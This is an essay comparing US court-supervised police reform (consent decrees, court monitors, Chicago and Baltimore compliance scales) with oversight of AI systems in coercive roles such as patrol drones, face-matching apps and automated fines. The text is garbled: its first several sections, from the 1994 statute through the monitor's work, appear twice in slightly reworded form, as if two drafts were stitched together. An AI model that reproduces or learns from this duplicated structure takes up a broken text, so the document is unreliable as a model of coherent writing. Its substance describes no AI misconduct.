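# What court-supervised police reform teaches about overseeing AI in coercive roles

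## How a court supervises a police department

In the United States, a federal judge can supervise a police department that systematically breaks the law, usually through a consent decree, a court order to which the federal government and the city both agree. The decree binds the department to a list of reforms, and the judge can enforce it until the department has carried them out. Judges lack the time and expertise to inspect a police force, so the court appoints a monitor, an outside person or team who checks whether the department is following the order and reports back. Congress authorized these cases in 1994, and the first decree, in Pittsburgh, took effect in 1997. By January 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice had opened 69 formal investigations and reached 40 reform agreements, according to its report *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work* (2017).

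Police officers can stop, search and restrain people, and use force on them, without their consent. AI systems can take over parts of that work, and someone will have to oversee them. Nearly thirty years of attempts to supervise the police are a reasonable place to look for what works and what goes wrong.

### The 1994 statute

The law grew out of the March 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers, which a bystander filmed. An independent commission then reviewed the department's records. *Structural Reform Litigation in American Police Departments* (Rushin, 2015) reports that the commission found 183 officers with four or more allegations of excessive force, including one with 16. The department had upheld 42 of the 2,152 such allegations made by the public. Officers with the most allegations had very positive performance reviews, and convicting the men in the video would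 not have fixed any of these problems.

Under federal law at the time, courts could exclude illegally obtained evidence from a trial, and people whom officers had harmed could sue for money, but neither remedy required a department to change how it trained or disciplined its officers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, to seek an order against the department's use of a chokehold, because officers were unlikely to choke him again. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 1980 that the Justice Department could not seek such orders either unless Congress authorised it.

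Congress did so in a short provision of a large crime bill. Lawyers long called it section 14141, and it is now codified at 34 U.S.C. § 12601. The U.S. Code's *§ 12601. Cause of action* (2023) prohibits any governmental authority from engaging in "a pattern or practice of conduct by law enforcement officers" that deprives people of their rights under the Constitution or federal law. When the Attorney General has reasonable cause to believe that this has happened, he or she may sue for an order to end it. Individuals cannot sue to enforce the section, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming Patterns of Unconstitutional Policing* notes.

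Congress did not specify how many violations make a pattern, or what a judge may order to end one. Walker (2021), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, found that the bill attracted little debate and that Justice Department staff had to design the programme themselves. Before opening a case, staff ask whether the allegations, if true, would describe a violation of federal law and show repeated conduct by the agency rather than isolated lapses.

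The second question matters because the answer affects which remedy will work. One unlawful shooting may be the fault of one officer, and a prosecution or a damages suit can deal with it. When many officers do the same thing and their superiors tolerate it, the cause is probably policy, training or discipline, which only the agency can change. Walker gives the example of Cleveland, where supervisors wrote inadequate reports on their officers' use of force and commanders approved nearly all of the reports without comment.

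Suppose a city flies an unarmed patrol drone that detects suspected offences, follows people, gives spoken orders and summons officers. If its software picks out the wrong people night after night and nobody at headquarters checks, that looks much more like a pattern than a single incident of following the wrong person home would. But Section 12601 covers conduct by officers, officials and employees, and a drone is none of these, so a federal case would probably have to rest on what the people who deployed it did or failed to do.

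### From investigation to decree

The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and the Justice Department has always found more candidates than it could investigate. Its lawyers start with a confidential preliminary inquiry, drawing on complaints, press reports and existing lawsuits. When they choose which cases to open formally, they consider whether the problem is common to many departments or newly emerging, because a reform in one city might then set a standard for others. The departments under decree are therefore not simply the worst in the country, which matters when researchers compare them with other departments.

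New Orleans shows how a case runs. Mayor Mitchell Landrieu invited Justice Department investigators to the city in May 2010. They toured police facilities, interviewed commanders and officers, met residents and read more than 36,000 pages of documents, according to *The Consent Decree*, the court-appointed monitor's history of the case. In March 2011 the Justice Department reported, among other findings, that officers had systematically undercounted rapes and other sex crimes and had wrongly arrested transgender women for prostitution.

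A findings report gives the government's own conclusions, and usually no court tests them. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), a critique from the police officers' association PORAC, objects that the Justice Department relies on its own investigations to avoid having to prove a pattern in court. PORAC has an obvious interest, but the description is broadly right. New Orleans, for example, signed its decree without admitting that anyone had acted unlawfully. A city that disputes the findings can refuse to sign, which forces the government to sue and prove its case, but few cities have done this.

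Negotiations in New Orleans took another sixteen months. The two sides submitted a proposed decree in July 2012, and Judge Susie Morgan of the federal district court approved it on January 11, 2013. Twenty days later the city asked her to cancel it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of New Orleans*, the city's lawyers complained that the Justice Department had waited until after the signing to disclose that a separate case about the local jail would likely cost $35 million. The decree stayed in force, which shows how hard it is for a city to withdraw its consent after a court has approved a decree.

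The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Amended and Restated Consent Decree Regarding the New Orleans Police Department*, in force from 2018, has 492 numbered paragraphs in nineteen parts. They cover the use of force, police dogs, vehicle pursuits, stops and searches, interrogations, photographic line-ups, sexual assault cases, recruitment, promotions, officers' off-duty jobs and the handling of complaints. The city called the original decree the most expansive in the nation, so this one is among the broadest, but decrees generally prescribe changes in about this much detail.

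### The monitor's work

A monitor is the court's agent and answers to the judge. But in New Orleans, the city and the Justice Department chose the monitor together, subject to the judge's approval, and the city pays the fees. The decree allowed 90 days to choose a monitor, but the monitor was not appointed until August 2013, seven months after the judge approved the decree and more than three years after the investigation began. The job is usually too broad for one person, and Barge and colleagues describe teams of lawyers, former police commanders, statisticians and people who know the city's neighbourhoods.

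The monitor first writes a plan. In New Orleans, it was due within 90 days and had to schedule an audit of every requirement in the first two years, then at least once a year. The monitor also tracks outcome measures of what happens to the public, such as the rate of force per arrest. At least 90 days before each audit or assessment, the monitor sends both parties the proposed method. They may object, and the monitor must then either change the method or explain in writing why not. This notice is fair to the department, but it also means the department knows in advance how the monitor will test it.

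The monitor reports at fixed intervals. The New Orleans decree called for a public report every quarter, filed with the court. For each requirement, the report had to show whether the department had written it into policy, trained its staff on it and put it into practice. The city and the Justice Department were to receive a draft at least ten business days beforehand and could comment on it. Cleveland's monitor reports twice a year. The Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *Eighteenth Semiannual Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, a decade into that decree.

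Monitors also advise the department. If a draft policy on force falls short of the decree, the monitor should point this out before officers are trained on it. In Albuquerque, according to Walker, the monitoring team once spent an entire reporting period on technical help. Barge and colleagues, two of whose advisers had been monitors, warn that monitors who write the department's policies are less credible when they come to grade them.

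## How a court supervises a police department

In the United States, a federal judge can supervise a police department that systematically breaks the law. The usual instrument is a consent decree, a court order that the federal government and the city both agree to. It lists reforms the department must make, and the judge can enforce it until the department has made them. Judges have little time to inspect a police force themselves, so the court appoints a monitor, an outside person or team who checks whether the department is following the order and reports back. In 1994 Congress authorized the Justice Department to bring these cases, and the first decree, in Pittsburgh, took effect in 1997. By January 2017 the Justice Department had opened 69 formal investigations and reached 40 reform agreements, according to its report *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work*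 (2017).

Police officers can stop, search, restrain and use force on people without their consent. AI systems can take over parts of that work, and someone will have to oversee them. Nearly thirty years of attempts to supervise the police are a reasonable place to look for what works and what goes wrong.

### The 1994 statute

The law grew out of the March 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers, which a bystander filmed. An independent commission then reviewed the department's records. *Structural Reform Litigation in American Police Departments* (Rushin, 2015) reports that the commission found 183 officers with four or more allegations of excessive force against them, including one with 16. Members of the public had made 2,152 such allegations, of which the department upheld 42. Officers with the most allegations had very positive performance reviews. Convicting the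 officers in the video would not have fixed these department-wide problems.

Under federal law at the time, courts could exclude illegally obtained evidence, and people whom officers had harmed could sue for money, but neither remedy directly required a department to change how it trained or disciplined officers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked asked for an order against the department's use of chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring that claim, because he was not likely to be choked again. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1980 that the Justice Department could not seek such orders either unless Congress authorised it to.

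Congress authorized federal suits against police departments in a short provision of a large crime bill. Lawyers long called it section 14141, and it is now 34 U.S.C. § 12601. Under the statute (U.S. Code, *§ 12601. Cause of action*, 2023), a governmental authority may not have a "pattern or practice" of police conduct that violates people's rights under the Constitution or federal law. The Attorney General may sue for an order to end such conduct when there is reasonable cause to believe it has occurred. Private individuals cannot sue under the section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming Patterns of Unconstitutional Policing*.

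Congress did not specify how many violations make a pattern, or what a judge may order to end one. *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017* (Walker, 2021) found that the bill attracted little debate and that Justice Department staff had to design the programme themselves. Before opening a case, staff ask whether the allegations, if true, would show a violation of federal law, and whether they would show repeated conduct by the agency rather than isolated lapses.

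Whether misconduct is repeated matters because it affects the remedy. One unlawful shooting may be the fault of one officer, and a prosecutor or a damages suit can deal with it. When many officers do the same thing and their superiors tolerate it, the cause is probably policy, training or discipline, which only the agency can change. Walker's example is Cleveland, where supervisors wrote inadequate reports on their officers' use of force and commanders approved nearly all of them without comment.

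Suppose a city flies an unarmed patrol drone that detects suspected offences, follows people, gives spoken orders and summons officers. Following the wrong person home once is an incident, but if the drone's software picks out the wrong people night after night and nobody at headquarters checks, that looks much more like a pattern. But Section 12601 covers conduct by officers, officials and employees, and a drone is none of these, so a federal case would probably have to be based on what the people who deployed it did or failed to do.

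### From investigation to decree

The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and the Justice Department has found far more candidates for investigation than it could take on. Its lawyers start with a confidential preliminary inquiry, drawing on complaints, press reports and existing lawsuits. When deciding which formal investigations to open, they consider whether the problem is common to many departments or newly emerging, because a reform in one city might then set a standard for others. Researchers who compare departments under decree with the rest therefore can't assume that they are simply the worst in the country.

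In New Orleans, for example, the city invited Justice Department investigators to examine its police in May 2010. According to *The Consent Decree*, the consent decree monitor's history of the case, they toured police facilities, interviewed commanders and officers, met residents and read more than 36,000 pages of documents. In March 2011 the Justice Department reported, among other findings, that officers had systematically undercounted rapes and other sex crimes and had wrongly arrested transgender women for prostitution.

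A findings report is the government's own conclusion, and usually no court tests it. PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), a critique from a police officers' association, complains that the Justice Department avoids having to prove a pattern in court by relying on its own investigations. PORAC has an obvious interest, but the description is broadly right. New Orleans, for example, signed its decree without admitting that anyone had broken the law. A city that disputes the findings can refuse to sign and make the government sue and prove its case, though few have done so.

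Negotiations in New Orleans took another sixteen months. The two sides submitted a proposed decree in July 2012, and Judge Susie Morgan of the federal district court approved it on January 11, 2013. Twenty days later the city asked her to cancel it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of New Orleans*, the city's lawyers complained that the Justice Department had waited until after the signing to disclose that reform of the local jail, the subject of a separate case, would likely cost $35 million. The decree stayed in force, which illustrates how hard it is to withdraw consent once a judge has approved it.

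The 2018 version, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Amended and Restated Consent Decree Regarding the New Orleans Police Department*, has 492 numbered paragraphs in nineteen parts. They cover the use of force, police dogs, vehicle pursuits, stops and searches, interrogations, photographic line-ups, sexual assault cases, recruitment, promotions, officers' off-duty jobs and the handling of complaints. The City of New Orleans' *NOPD Regulations* page calls the original decree the most expansive in the nation, but other decrees also contain long lists of detailed, numbered duties.

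### The monitor's work

A monitor is an agent of the court and answers to the judge. In New Orleans, however, the decree required the city and the Justice Department to choose the monitor together, subject to the judge's approval, and required the city to pay the fees. The decree allowed 90 days for the choice, but the appointment came in August 2013, seven months after the judge approved the decree and more than three years after the investigation began. The job is usually too broad for one person, and Barge and colleagues describe teams of lawyers, policing experts, statisticians and people who know the city's neighbourhoods.

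The monitor begins with a plan. In New Orleans it was due within 90 days and had to schedule an audit of every requirement in the first two years, then at least once a year. The monitor also tracks outcome measures, which are figures for what happens to the public, such as the rate of force per arrest. At least 90 days before each audit or assessment, the monitor sends both parties the proposed method. If they object, the monitor must either change the method or explain in writing why not. This is fair to the department, and it also lets the department know well in advance how the monitor will test it.

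The monitor reports at fixed intervals. The New Orleans decree called for a public report to the court every quarter, showing for each requirement whether the department had written it into policy, trained its staff on it and put it into practice. The city and the Justice Department were to receive a draft at least ten business days beforehand and could comment on it. Cleveland's monitor reports twice a year; the Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *Eighteenth Semiannual Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025.

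Monitors also advise the department. If a draft policy on force falls short of the decree, a sensible monitor points this out before the department trains its officers on it. In Albuquerque, according to Walker, the monitoring team once spent an entire reporting period on technical help. Barge, a former monitor in Cleveland, and his co-authors warn that monitors who write the department's policies are less credible when they later assess them.

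Monitors do not run the department. They do not deploy officers, write budgets, or hire, fire or discipline anyone, and they cannot add requirements to the decree. In New Orleans, for example, the decree requires the department to send the monitor every investigation of a serious use of force before closing it. If the monitor thinks the investigation is incomplete or its findings are weakly supported, he or she writes instructions for finishing it. The police superintendent decides whether to follow them, and need only explain a refusal in writing.

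Monitors also do most of their work after the fact. They assess how a department has performed across many past incidents and seldom step in during one. A monitor of this kind could tell a judge that the patrol drone had followed the wrong people all spring, but someone else would have to ground it while it was following them.

The judge has power over the city and can overrule the monitor, settle disputes about what the decree means and hold a party in contempt of court. The Justice Department remains a party to the case. It typically reviews and approves new policies and training, and it can ask the judge to enforce the decree. The city is legally responsible for its police, pays for the reforms and must prove that it has complied. Investigators interview residents, the monitor must meet with residents to explain the reports, and in New Orleans a police-community advisory board sets the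 agenda for quarterly meetings with commanders. A resident who sees the department ignoring the decree can tell the monitor or the parties, but has no right under the decree to take the matter to the judge.

### Sustainment and termination

Before a decree can end, the department must stay in compliance for a set time, called the sustainment period, which was two years in New Orleans. The city could satisfy the decree there either by sustaining compliance with every material requirement or by showing, through the outcome measures, sustained and continuing improvement in constitutional policing. The city and the Justice Department could then jointly ask the judge to end the case. If they disagreed, the city could file its own motion after six years, and the Justice Department had 60 days to object. If it objected, the judge would hold a hearing at which the city had to prove its compliance.

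Walker writes that decrees nominally last five years but that many run longer. In Rushin's 2015 data, cases had taken between five and about twelve years. New Orleans had aimed to finish in four years. Well over ten years after signing, the parties were asking Judge Morgan to approve a sustainment plan, while the city was also asking her to terminate the decree. She ruled on both motions together in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons*.

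### Other kinds of order

Of the Justice Department's 40 agreements up to 2017, 20 were consent decrees and 20 were memoranda of agreement, which are out-of-court settlements. Some memoranda are nearly identical to decrees in content, but no judge oversees them, and if the city breaks its promises, the Justice Department must file a lawsuit to enforce them. The early agreements with Washington, DC, and Cincinnati included a clause that let the Justice Department ask a judge to convert them into decrees.

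A technical assistance letter, which describes problems and recommends changes, is weaker still. The Justice Department sent such letters to Cleveland and Miami in the early 2000s, and later had to reopen both cases and obtain binding reforms. Walker concludes that serious reform may need a judge to enforce it. Two cities are thin evidence for that, and Walker acknowledges that the first investigators may have missed existing abuses.

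States can also obtain decrees. Minneapolis agreed to one with Minnesota after a state investigation, separately from any federal action, and Chicago's came from a suit by the Illinois attorney general. In these cases the state is the party that can go back to the judge.

Oakland's supervision came from the settlement of a class action by 119 people over a group of officers whom prosecutors charged with false arrests, planting evidence and beatings. ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026) reports that the city paid $11 million and accepted 51 reforms, which an outside monitor and a federal judge oversaw from 2003 until September 2026. The plaintiffs sued under an older civil rights law, not the 1994 statute. *Lyons* makes such orders hard to win in court, but it does not stop a city from agreeing to one. Because the plaintiffs' lawyers handled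 the case against the city, Oakland's supervision did not depend on who was running the Justice Department.

### The programme in late 2026

That difference now matters a good deal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all federal decrees with police agencies, and within a month the Justice Department had closed most of its open investigations and withdrawn from decrees that judges had not yet approved. The MacArthur Justice Center, an advocacy group, counted fewer than 20 of the department's civil rights lawyers still working on such cases in April 2026, down from more than 70 at the end of 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police*, 2026).

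Decrees already in force do not lapse when the government loses interest, because only a judge can end them. Several have ended since 2025, but Baltimore's decree and Chicago's state decree are still in force. In October 2026 Judge James Bredar praised the Baltimore department's progress but said he could not release it until it dealt with its shortage of officers and overhauled its disciplinary system, as Mann (2026) reported in *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*. Private groups have also begun to bring cases. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Phoenix in June 2026, according to Sanders (2026) in *Trump's DOJ said police reform was 'factually unjustified.'* If a city will not agree to reforms, such plaintiffs will have to meet the standing requirement in *Lyons* before a judge can order them.

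## What counts as AI in a coercive role

An AI system has a coercive role when its output can lead to a person being restrained, penalised, searched or subjected to force without their agreement. The output can do this directly, as when a camera system issues a fine, or through an official, as when an officer uses software to decide whom to stop. The definition depends on the task, so the same technology can have a coercive role in one use and not in another. A plate reader has no coercive role when it opens a car park's gate for subscribers, but it has one when police use it to choose which cars to pull over.

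The US government applies a similar test to its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets their rules on AI, classes a use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) removed this label from a visa database that officers search with facial recognition. DHS said the results were not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true of the database, but almost any agency could avoid the label by pointing to something else its officers considered. An AI system can therefore have a coercive role even if its output isn't the main reason for what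 happens to the person.

The definition still needs a limit, because nearly everything a police department does affects who gets stopped. A system counts only if its output identifies a particular person, vehicle or place for someone to act on, so software that schedules patrol shifts doesn't count.

### Hard cases

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a face or fingerprint with government records and shows possible matches. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents have used it while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites a government document indicating that ICE lets nobody opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. Although an agent is free to ignore a match,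 the app has a coercive role because a match gives the agent a reason to hold someone. The live face-match alerts that a private camera network sent to police officers' phones in New Orleans had a coercive role for the same reason.

AI-drafted police reports are harder to classify. Several companies sell software that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft, which the officer edits and signs. A report doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but prosecutors rely on it to charge people, and officers use it to ask judges for warrants. Drafting counts as a coercive role when the report supports an arrest, a charge or a search, but not when it records a lost bicycle.

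A speed camera that issues fines has a coercive role however simple its software is, since the driver must pay or contest the fine.

Whether a drone sent to an emergency call has a coercive role depends on the call. Tucson has begun a one-year pilot that sends drones to emergencies such as fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues (Cree, 2026, *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*). A flight to a river rescue coerces nobody. But in Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones have also helped police find fleeing suspects (FireRescue1, 2026, *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views*). The manufacturer Skydio quotes a police commander in Lakewood, who said that drones there had handled over 1,200 calls in 22 weeks. The department cleared 41% of those calls without sending an officer, and the commander credited the drones with 115 arrests. These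 figures come from a sales page, but the drones do seem to have spared some people a visit from the police and led to the arrest of others. A fleet that is used both to help people and to help police make arrests should count as coercive, because nobody can know at launch which a flight will end up doing.

A robot able to use force counts as AI in a coercive role only if software helps choose the target or the moment. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remotely controlled robot. Officers chose the target and set off the charge, so the robot does not count. It would have counted if software had picked out the target, even if an officer had approved the detonation.

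### The scale of delegation

Systems with coercive roles differ a great deal in how much they leave to a person. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports a fact, or a possible fact, about a person, vehicle or place | Decides whether to act, and how |
| Recommends | Proposes a specific step, or ranks people for one | Approves, changes or rejects the step before it happens |
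| Acts unless stopped | Takes the step | Watches, and can interrupt |
| Acts alone | Takes the step | Finds out afterwards, if at all |

An autonomous enforcement system is an AI system in a coercive role that takes at least one step against a person without a human deciding on that step. This includes systems that act unless stopped, because being able to stop a step is not the same as deciding on it. The level of autonomy applies to each step rather than to the whole system, so one system may operate at several levels in a single encounter.

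Mobile Fortify's role is to inform, since DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes software that returns possible matches with biographic details, and the agent decides what to do about them. ICE's "Hurricane Score," used from 2019 until ICE retired it in 2026, rated people awaiting immigration decisions outside detention from one to five, with higher scores for those thought more likely to abscond. It is better described as recommending, because it ranked people for closer attention. An AI-drafted report also belongs in the recommending category, since the officer receives a finished text to sign.

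Some drone launches are still at the recommending level. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers and drones, describes a reader that spots a stolen car and sends its location to a drone operator, who decides whether to launch and can do so with one click. In Winston-Salem, software transcribes and summarises emergency calls for drone operators while the caller is still talking, and Skydio says a drone is in the air within 10 seconds of the call. An operator working at that speed knows very little when deciding to launch.

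Drones can also launch without anyone clicking a button. Skydio advertises that alerts from gunshot sensors can start a launch automatically, and SoundThinking (2025), which makes the ShotSpotter sensors, describes the same arrangement. These are vendors' descriptions of what their products can do, and police departments may choose to have a person approve each launch. DroneDJ (2026) reports that Montevideo has set up a citywide system in which a detected gunshot can automatically dispatch a nearby drone. A person may still be involved earlier. In SoundThinking's account of the Omaha police programme, *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, a human reviewer first confirms that the sound was gunfire, which is different from deciding to send a camera after whoever is nearby.

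Once a drone is airborne, software can do most of the flying. The trade site DroneXL (March 2026) reported that 14 American agencies, including the New York City police, had Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permission for one pilot to fly up to four Skydio drones at once. The software plans each route around buildings and terrain. The pilot can take over any one drone with a click, or order all of them to pause, descend or return. The software acts unless the pilot stops it, and the pilot may be watching four drones at the same time.

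It is debatable whether an automatic drone launch is a step against a person. The drone flies to a place rather than following a person, and American courts have generally let police look down from public airspace without a warrant. The case for calling it a step against a person is much stronger if the software then keeps the camera on someone who is walking away.

Traffic fines are the main example of software acting alone. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities used a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of an automated decision. In many American cities, a person checks each photograph before the notice goes out, so the camera system only recommends a fine.

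Software already matches faces, reads number plates, launches and flies some police drones and, in some places, issues fines, all without a human decision in the individual case. With these systems, a person still decides whether to arrest someone, physically search them or use force, but how much that protects anyone depends on how often the person disagrees with the software.

### Who answers for these systems

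Police drones are spreading quickly in the United States, and responsibility for them is scattered. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained the federal waivers needed for drone programmes, though not all have launched one, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026). Phoenix's police and fire departments launched theirs at the start of December (O'Kelley, 2026).

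The FAA regulates police drones for air safety and little else. Its waivers last 48 months and require no routine reports on drone use, although operators must still report incidents, according to DroneXL (2026). Cities and states decide how police may use the cameras. In California, police must give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones, so a city council can object before anyone signs a contract. They must also report on the drones' use every year. Elsewhere, the council's say depends on local law. Some departments publish data on their flights, but they often choose how much to disclose. Skydio's public dashboard always shows the date and time, while police decide how much detail to give about the location and the incident.

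Federal agencies have more formal duties. For a high-impact use, OMB requires them to test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm, provide training, and include a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system. The inventory that DHS published in January listed Mobile Fortify as in use since May 2025, with all eight safeguards still "in progress". DHS filled in most such gaps in July, three months after the deadline. In the same update, ICE relabelled its plate-reading tool a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the information about its safeguards. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum requirements, so the new label could exempt the tool.

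According to ICE's inventory entry, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models behind Mobile Fortify. Customs and Border Protection owns and operates them, and the vendor NEC supplies the matching technology, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported. Someone whom the app wrongly matched would have three organisations to ask about the error. OMB's rules bind only federal agencies, so a city police department that bought the same product would not have to follow them.

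The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to both the vendor (which it calls the provider) and the operator (the deployer). The European Commission's *Article 26* summary lists the operator's duties for a high-risk system, which include providing competent human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months, reporting incidents and, for public authorities, registering in an EU database. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can also ask the operator to explain the system's part in it.

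These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which covers many police systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a police force that starts using a listed system before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly after the 2027 date. For software that is updated every month, someone will have to decide when small updates add up to a significant change. The Act's bans, including one on most live facial recognition by police in public places, have applied since February 2025.

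Many coercive systems may never count as high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects regulators to use them as a benchmark. The draft excludes plate readers, gunshot detectors, weapon detectors and software that spots speeding or red-light offences from the high-risk list. A drone that assesses a crime scene for armed people is not high-risk on that basis alone, though biometric features could make it so. The Commission reasons that such tools examine vehicles, sounds, objects and places and do not profile individuals, although drivers are still fined for the offences the software spots. A vendor could also assemble much of a patrol drone from these components, and regulators would then have to classify the combination by its purpose.

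Military targeting is extremely coercive, but civil courts do not supervise it in this way. Section 12601 covers law enforcement, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. American judges also generally refuse to review decisions to strike targets abroad. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed. The owners had sued over the government's claim that the factory was linked to terrorism, and the court held that such judgements belong to the President and Congress. A monitor for a targeting system would therefore have no judge to report to, and experience with police departments offers little guidance on how to work without one.

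### The patrol drone

The hypothetical patrol drone is more autonomous than the drones American police fly now. MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023) found that most programmes sent drones only in response to calls for help and did not typically use them for routine patrol. The patrol drone looks for suspected offences without waiting for a call and acts on what it finds without a human deciding each step, though a pilot at headquarters can interrupt. That places it at "acts unless stopped" and makes it an autonomous enforcement system. Only the officers it summons can search or arrest anyone.

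The city police department is the operator, and a private company is the vendor. Assume the drone is a fleet running identical software, with 100,000 encounters a year and monthly software updates from the vendor. An encounter is any time the drone follows a person, gives an order or summons officers about someone. The figure of 100,000 is deliberately large. Las Vegas police logged more than 10,000 drone flights in 2025, the most of any American police force, although one flight can involve several people.

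At that rate, the drone has an encounter about every five minutes, day and night, and each version of its software handles roughly 8,300 encounters before the next one replaces it. If the drone wrongly singled out 1% of the people it encountered, it would wrong 1,000 people a year. The New Orleans monitor had to show the parties its method at least 90 days before an audit. In 90 days the drone would have about 25,000 encounters and three software updates, so the version the monitor had planned to test would have been replaced before the audit began.

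## What compliance means and how it is measured

A police department can comply with a consent decree on paper, in training or in practice. Suppose the decree requires officers to try to calm a situation before using force. The department can write that rule into its manual and teach it to every officer, but officers may still ignore it on the street. Monitors therefore grade compliance with each requirement in stages. Many decrees don't include a scale for this, so the monitor and the parties devise one, and the scales differ between cities.

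### Scales in Cleveland, Baltimore and Chicago

Barge and colleagues, who wrote a federally funded guide for monitors, set out the Cleveland and Baltimore scales. Hickey (2026), in *Independent Monitoring Report 13*, defines the three levels that she uses as Chicago's court-appointed monitor. The scales line up roughly like this:

| Where the department stands | Cleveland | Baltimore | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
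| Still writing the policy | Non-compliance or partial | 2 | None |
| Policy finished, training under way | Partial | 3 | Preliminary |
| Staff trained, consistent practice not yet shown | Partial or operational | 4a to 4c | Secondary |
| Consistent practice shown | General | 4d | Full |

Cleveland's "partial compliance" can describe a department that has taken a few small steps or one that is close to full compliance. Operational compliance means that a reform is in use, but too little time has passed or too few incidents have occurred to show that it works consistently. Baltimore has two further scores for whole sections of its decree, such as the one on force. A section earns 5a when the department has met every requirement in it, and 5b when the department has continued to meet them for the period the decree sets. The public can look up the latest scores on the Baltimore Police Department's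 *Consent Decree Progress Dashboard*.

Monitors can easily give credit too early. Some requirements only tell a department to adopt a policy with certain contents, and Baltimore's monitors at first scored several of these as 4d once the department had written the policy and trained its officers. The Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team's *Compliance Review and Outcome Assessment Regarding Use of Force* (2022) lowered those scores to 4c. The monitors explained that officers' conduct had not got worse, but that without evidence of what officers did on the street, the reforms would be only "paper" ones.

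For the patrol drone, the paper stage would be the city's written rules, such as a ban on following anyone over a private garden. The city would have to train the pilots and the officers the drone summons, and the vendor would have to build the rule into the software and test it. Passing the vendor's tests would only bring the drone to Chicago's secondary level, because only records of real encounters could show that it didn't follow people over gardens. Cleveland's requirement of enough time as well as enough incidents would be hard to apply. A month would give the monitor plenty of encounters, but those from July would be little evidence of how the drone behaves on winter nights, and the vendor might have changed the software by August.

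### Chicago's 99%

In October 2026 Hickey's team reported that Chicago had reached at least preliminary compliance with 99% of the decree's original requirements. Preliminary compliance usually means that the city has written an acceptable policy, so the figure shows that Chicago has nearly finished writing policies, but not how many of them officers follow.

The figures for the higher levels are more useful. Chicago's levels are cumulative, so a paragraph that reaches full compliance also counts towards the two levels below. According to Hecke (2026), in *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements*, by the end of June Chicago had reached at least preliminary compliance with 546 of the original paragraphs, at least secondary compliance with 428 (78%) and full compliance with 188 (34%). For the other 358 of those 546 paragraphs, the city had done at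 least the groundwork but had not shown that the reform worked in practice. The decree has since grown to 609 paragraphs. According to WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026), Chicago has reached no compliance with 1% of them, only preliminary compliance with about 25%, only secondary compliance with 41% and full compliance with 32%.

The gap between some compliance and full compliance used to be wider. In her eighth report, which covered the first half of 2023, Hickey found some level of compliance with 85% of paragraphs and full compliance with 33 of 552 (6%), according to WTTW News' *Maggie Hickey*. Two years later the figures were 94% and 23%, according to *Independent Monitoring Report 12*. Another 42 of the original paragraphs reached full compliance in the first half of 2026. At that pace the remaining 364 would take more than four years, and the hardest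 may well come last.

Chicago is furthest behind on some of the rules that matter most to people on the street. The parties later added a section on investigatory stops, pat-downs and loitering to the decree. At the end of 2025, Hickey assessed 57 of the section's paragraphs and found at least preliminary compliance with 45, at least secondary compliance with ten and full compliance with five. The city had therefore shown that it followed fewer than one in ten of the paragraphs she assessed.

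The percentage of paragraphs in compliance is a crude measure, because one paragraph may take an afternoon to carry out and another several years. It can also make a department look worse than it is. Chicago counts as non-compliant until it has given the monitor enough proof in time for her to review it, so some paragraphs may lack full compliance only because the paperwork was late.

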